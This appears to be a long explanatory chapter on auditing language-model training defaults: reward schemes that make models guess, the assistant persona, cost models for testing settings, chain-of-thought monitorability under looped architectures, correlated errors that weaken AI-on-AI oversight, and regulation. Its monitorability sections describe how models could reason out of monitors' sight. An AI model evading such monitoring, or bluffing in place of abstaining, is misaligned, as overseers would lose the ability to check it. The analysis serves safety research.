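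OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. Ordinary grading counts only correct answers, so it puts the older model ahead by 2 points. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4. This shows how grading affects a ranking, but because the models differ in many ways, it doesn't show what caused the guessing.

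The argument describes a model that maximises its score, but a benchmark affects training only if developers choose models by their benchmark scores or use the same grading as a reward. The second case occurs in GRPO. If a model abstains in seven of eight attempts and makes one lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance.

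Kalai and colleagues also argue that some false answers originate in pretraining, where rare facts have no pattern to learn, so better grading can't remove every cause. Wei Xing, a mathematician, raised another objection in The Conversation in 2025, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know", which gives companies a reason to keep the guessing. That would put private profit at odds with public benefit, though Xing's prediction about users is not experimental evidence.

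Experiments support the main claim about rewards. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80 percent. Making 10 percent of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of that drop. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and reported 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four tests of knowledge.

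Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the model answering but make it state a confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$z-(q-z)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. It therefore still gains by choosing its most probable answer, but loses by overstating its confidence. In the experiments, stated confidence became much more accurate with no loss of correct answers.

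Right-or-wrong grading of factual questions belongs under *contradicted by later tests*, and those tests measured truthfulness directly. Such grading is easier to defend for code or proofs that a computer checks before anyone relies on them, because a wrong guess there does little harm. An auditor should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

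### The helpful, honest and harmless assistant

The last default is the model's character. Most chat models present themselves as a polite, helpful AI assistant that declines to do harm. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave an early, influential description of this character, proposing "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a simple standard for an aligned assistant.

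No such assistant was available to copy, so they wrote one. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and an AI that was always courteous and accurate. A pretrained model that read the prompt would continue in the same style. They then trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always present, by minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and the formula measures how far apart their predictions are. These methods improved scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the benefit grew with model size. The experiments compared a model with and without this character. They did not compare it with other possible characters.

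The standard soon spread. In 2022, Anthropic used human preferences to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI adopted all three terms, "helpful, honest and harmless", in its paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, people posted many of its conversations online, and these became training text for other developers' models. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A developer can therefore inherit parts of the assistant's character without choosing them, just as it can inherit a filter that someone else applied to a dataset it downloads.

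In a 2025 essay, *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that this origin still shapes behaviour. A pretrained model predicts text by inferring what kind of person wrote it, and for a human author it can draw on many texts by similar people. The 2021 assistant had no such record, and its creators specified its manners but hardly anything about its inner life or its reasons. On this account, a model has to fill the gap from the text about AI in its training data, including science fiction, chatbot clichés and researchers' predictions that AI will deceive people. The essay adds that safety tests which place the assistant in melodramatic scenarios may prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect, and it urges developers to write a better character.

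This remains an argument because no experiment has isolated the influence of the 2021 character. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues gives it some indirect support, but OpenAI's follow-up suggests that later training can override what a model has read about AI.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for the main direction in models' internal activity that separates the usual assistant from other characters a model can play. A similar direction already existed in pretrained models, where it was associated with helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. The assistant character may therefore have more human material behind it than nostalgebraist suggests. The finding doesn't show which material guides a model in an unfamiliar, high-stakes situation.

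Developers have also started to describe the character they want an AI to have. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets out values and reasons at length, and encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that need not resemble the AIs of fiction. This answers the complaint that nobody has written the character properly, but it doesn't establish whether the older stereotype still affects the models' behaviour.

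The choice of an assistant character over alternatives belongs under *never tested*, although researchers have tested many ways of training that character. They could test the choice directly by pretraining several models, half of them on text without discussion of AI assistants. They would then train copies of each model to give the same answers, but with a different description of who is speaking for each copy, such as an AI assistant, a human professional or a new kind of entity with stated values. If the argument in *the void* is right, the copies should behave differently in high-stakes scenarios that the training examples don't cover, and the differences should be largest in models pretrained on the most text about AI.

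## Replacing a default or keeping it

An audit of a training recipe usually turns up more doubtful settings than a developer has the resources to test, so the developer has to choose which ones to test and then decide what to do with the results.

### The procedure

1. **Rank the settings.** For each setting, the auditor estimates the probability $p$ that an available alternative would be safer, the harm $H$ that switching would then avoid, and the cost $T$ of a test. Settings with the highest $pH/T$ come first. The tracing record helps with $p$, since a setting that nobody has tested deserves more suspicion than one that has survived several comparisons. The learning rate for fine-tuning ranks high because several teams have measured its effect on refusals and a test is cheap. Adam's constants rank low because no study has linked them to behaviour.

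2. **Test small.** The small models need enough repeated runs to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

3. **Test at two or more larger sizes.** With only one larger size, the auditor can't tell a trend from noise. HybridNorm did better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and then diverged at 3 billion. The amount of training text should grow too, because the protection that Lu and colleagues got from inserting critiques of unsafe answers almost disappeared after 4 trillion tokens.

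4. **Re-tune the whole recipe.** Earlier teams chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings to suit the old default. They may also have added patches for its weaknesses, and the developer can now try removing these one at a time.

5. **Repeat the safety tests** on the re-tuned model, because re-tuning may have changed its behaviour again.

6. **Record the reason.** The entry should list the alternatives, the model sizes, the number of runs, the results and what would justify another look. A decision to keep a default needs an entry as well, or the next team will inherit a number without an explanation, as happened with clipping at 1.0.

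### What a decision might cost

Suppose a developer's data pipeline still uses a banned-word list that a classifier could replace. The figures here are illustrative. A small test at 1 billion parameters, with eight runs for each method, takes about 12,400 chip-hours, or 37,000 dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour. If the classifier does better, the developer pays 180,000 dollars for two runs with each method at both 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, with proportionally more text. Switching costs 50,000 dollars for filtering the data again, re-tuning and repeating the safety tests.

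The developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the list makes the model noticeably less safe than the classifier would, a 10 percent chance of the reverse, and a 70 percent chance that it makes no real difference. Ending up with the less safe option costs 2 million dollars in repairs, delay and harm to users. If $r$ is the chance that the replacement is worse, $S$ the switching cost, $T_1$ and $T_2$ the costs of the two tests, $m$ the chance that the small test misses a real improvement and $f$ the chance of a false alarm, the expected costs are

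$$\text{Leave}=pH,\qquad \text{Switch}=S+rH$$

$$\text{Test}=T_1+p\big[(1-m)(T_2+S)+mH\big]+f\,T_2$$

With $m$ at 20 percent and $f$ at about 2 percent, testing costs 157,000 dollars. The table repeats the calculation for two other cases. In the first, the developer counts only a tenth of the harm. In the second, the setting is a clipping threshold, there is a 1 percent chance that either option is noticeably less safe, and the other costs are unchanged.

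| Expected cost, thousands of dollars | Word list | Word list, a tenth of the harm | Clipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Switch without testing | 250 | 70 | 70 |
| Test, then decide | 157 | 85 | 47 |

Testing is the best choice for the word list, and leaving the setting alone is best for the clipping threshold. The threshold would be worth testing for safety only if the chance that it makes the model less safe were above about 3 percent. (It may still be worth testing for its effect on loss, which takes far fewer runs.)

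The middle column shows the gap between private and public benefit. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm saves money by keeping the list untested, even though testing it would be better for society as a whole.

The example favors testing by assuming that the larger test gives a conclusive answer, but two runs per side can reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. The probabilities are also guesses, so the developer should check whether different guesses would change the ranking of the three choices.

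### Evidence that may not carry over

A default that loses narrowly in a fair test may still be worth keeping. A company that has run a model for a year knows about failures that nobody would have thought to test for, and some of that knowledge applies only to models built the same way.

The 150-model study showed that a list of successful jailbreaks is mostly specific to one pretraining run, while failure rates carry over better to another run if the data stay the same. Detectors that read a model's internal activity also have to be rebuilt or rechecked for new weights.

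A developer loses least by replacing a default at a fresh start, because it loses much of this evidence then anyway. Changing several settings at once is riskier than changing one, because if safety test results get worse, the developer won't know which change to undo.

### Defaults that oversight relies on

Some defaults also let people supervise a model. Most reasoning models work through hard problems in ordinary language before they answer, producing text called a chain of thought. A person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers.

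*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. The paper has about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. In an ordinary Transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and only a written token can carry a result from the top back to the bottom. A network with 60 layers can therefore take at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write something down. Any longer chain of steps must pass through the text, and models that learned from human writing tend to use words in their usual sense.

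The inventors of the Transformer did not design it to make reasoning readable, so a developer could remove that benefit without intending to. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable language. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or looking good could make it a less faithful record. A new architecture could let a model do its long reasoning internally. They ask developers to consider monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour, when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a developer chooses an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, they suggest that the developer explain the decision in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release.

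This became a practical question in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI had used a looped Transformer for part of GPT-6 Astra. A looped Transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. If a 60-layer network ran a 20-layer block four times instead of once, it could take 120 steps between one written token and the next. Kahn cites studies in which looping cut the computing needed for a given performance by 50 to 90 percent, so other developers have a strong reason to adopt the design.

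OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that looping would become a new default as other companies adopted it and took it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, objects that looping doesn't suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as a larger ordinary model does. The evidence suggests that architecture and general improvement both matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity before post-training made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training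 on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. This affects almost every setting in a recipe. For example, a developer who adopts a better optimiser only to reduce the loss may also make the model slightly harder to monitor. Comparing models at equal loss would hide this effect, so the auditor should also measure monitorability at equal training budgets.

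One safety measure can also improve while another gets worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but less monitorable, and calls for ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the drop in monitorability to the looping. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

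These results justify extra caution about replacing such a default, but not a ban. Korbak and colleagues point out that a firm promise to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning itself. Some lost monitorability may also be recoverable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to shorten its reasoning, and the shorter reasoning left out information a monitor needed. They then trained the model further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the answer. On science questions, this recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the savings in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

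An auditor should also measure monitorability whenever a change affects the network's depth, the length of its reasoning or what reinforcement learning rewards. For example, dropping GRPO's division by length shortens the reasoning, but nobody has checked whether the shorter reasoning gives a monitor as much information.

### Whether models built alike fail alike

Keeping a default can be right for each developer and still be bad overall if it makes everyone's models fail in the same situations. Researchers call this monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who argued in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off because they all make the same mistakes.

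Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On the second, which had 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for those similarities.

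They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not be entirely unfair.

Shared mistakes are especially troublesome when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as the agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

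$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. Nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve.

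Copies of one model are the extreme case. If $n$ forecasters have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. A market of ten answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single copy.

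**The choice of baseline.** *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of easy yes-or-no questions right and 30 percent of tricky ones, and half the questions are tricky. If the models are independent at each level of difficulty, they will both be right or both be wrong 70 percent of the time. A baseline based only on their overall accuracy of 60 percent predicts 52 percent. The formula above then gives a similarity of 0.375, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty.

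The objection applies with more force to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. All three models share the outcome, so their errors correlate automatically. If half the events happened and two forecasters guessed independently at random, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would have a correlation of

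$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0625}=0.8$$

Without a better baseline, the reported figures are therefore not evidence of shared thinking. The judging experiment is stronger because it compares how one judge treats different models.

None of these studies isolates a training default such as an optimiser or a data filter. The 150-model study comes closest, and in it a second pretraining run with the same recipe produced most of the differences in which jailbreaks worked. Changing a setting only for variety therefore hardly seems worth the effort, since every variant also needs its own safety tests.

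Variety matters more when one model monitors or grades another. A developer can choose a monitor from a different model family, measure how often both models make the same mistake, and have people check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

### Who can run the tests

Open projects are the natural place to start because they publish what an auditor needs. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their data and code. DataDecide supplied the repeated pretraining runs for the 150-model study, and the Marin project publishes logs of its training runs, including those that vary a learning rate or batch size. But only the large laboratories can test a default at the size of their own models, and they have little commercial reason to publish whether a common setting is harmful.

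AI agents can now do much of the work. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 experiments to train the best language model they could with under 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one chip. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 bits per byte (lower is better), and agents using GPT-5.2 reached 0.970. GPT-5.2 in a simple loop that kept any change that helped reached 1.020. Each full campaign cost 150 to 200 dollars in model fees, not counting the chips.

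The failures matter to an auditor as much as the scores. With GPT-5.2, 38 percent of the experiments failed, mostly because of changes in PyTorch. A smaller model ran 33 experiments with a faulty scoring formula and diagnosed the mistake only after using up its budget. Both are older models, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but an auditor should still check the measurement before trusting any results.

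Noise affected the results too. Five repeats of GPT-5.2's experiments, starting from identical inputs, gave scores from 0.964 to 1.020. When Hogan and colleagues switched off the shared notes that let agents learn from earlier experiments, the score was 0.994, which they describe as 2.5 percent worse than the full system. But the five repeats of the full system also averaged 0.994, so this result provides no evidence that the notes help.

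An agent that searches for the best score changes many settings, so its final recipe shows little about the effect of any one of them. To audit a default, the agent needs instructions to run a controlled comparison of that setting alone and to report failures.

Agents reduce the labour needed to test a pretraining default, but not the chips, which account for most of the cost. Predicting how a run will end could save some of that cost. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20 percent of real training runs, including many from Marin, along with the settings and code. They scored predictions from 0, for repeating the last value seen, to 1, for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43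 and 0.13.

Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error in forecasting loss curves by 39 percent, which is a good reason to keep detailed logs. In a separate trial, two models ranked pairs of runs that differed by a code change. The change was described but had not yet taken effect, and the models ranked all 36 pairs correctly. Using forecasts to choose which pretraining runs to continue came close to the best final loss, with 34 to 43 percent less training budget than continuing the runs that were ahead at the time.

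No method could reliably pick out the runs that would later fail, and forecasts were much worse for runs with sparse public logs. The forecasts also all concern loss or reward, so they can't replace a safety test, which requires a finished, post-trained model. They might also help entrench a default. A language model is trained on the same papers that developers read, and if its forecasts favor the usual setting, a developer who follows them may stop the alternatives early. Running a few of the rejected alternatives to the end would show whether this happens.

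### What developers have to document

The EU comes closest to requiring a record of why a developer chose each setting. Annex XI of its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document the training process and the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. They must also document what the model is designed to optimise and how they obtained, cleaned and filtered the training data. The Act does not require a comparison with alternatives, so a company could presumably write that it had copied a setting from an earlier model.

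If asked, a company must give this documentation to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, or to national authorities. Businesses that build on the model get a shorter set of information, and the public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI duty unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

On readable reasoning, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice asks companies to send the AI Office the monitorability reports that the 2025 paper requested. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

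American state laws require less information about design. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to explain their choice of optimiser, architecture or tokeniser.

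Another California law, AB 2013, comes closer for data. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A company that applied a word list would have to disclose that it had filtered its data, but a high-level summary need not include the list or the number of pages removed. An auditor without access to the developer's records would still have to reconstruct most of the training recipe from papers and code.
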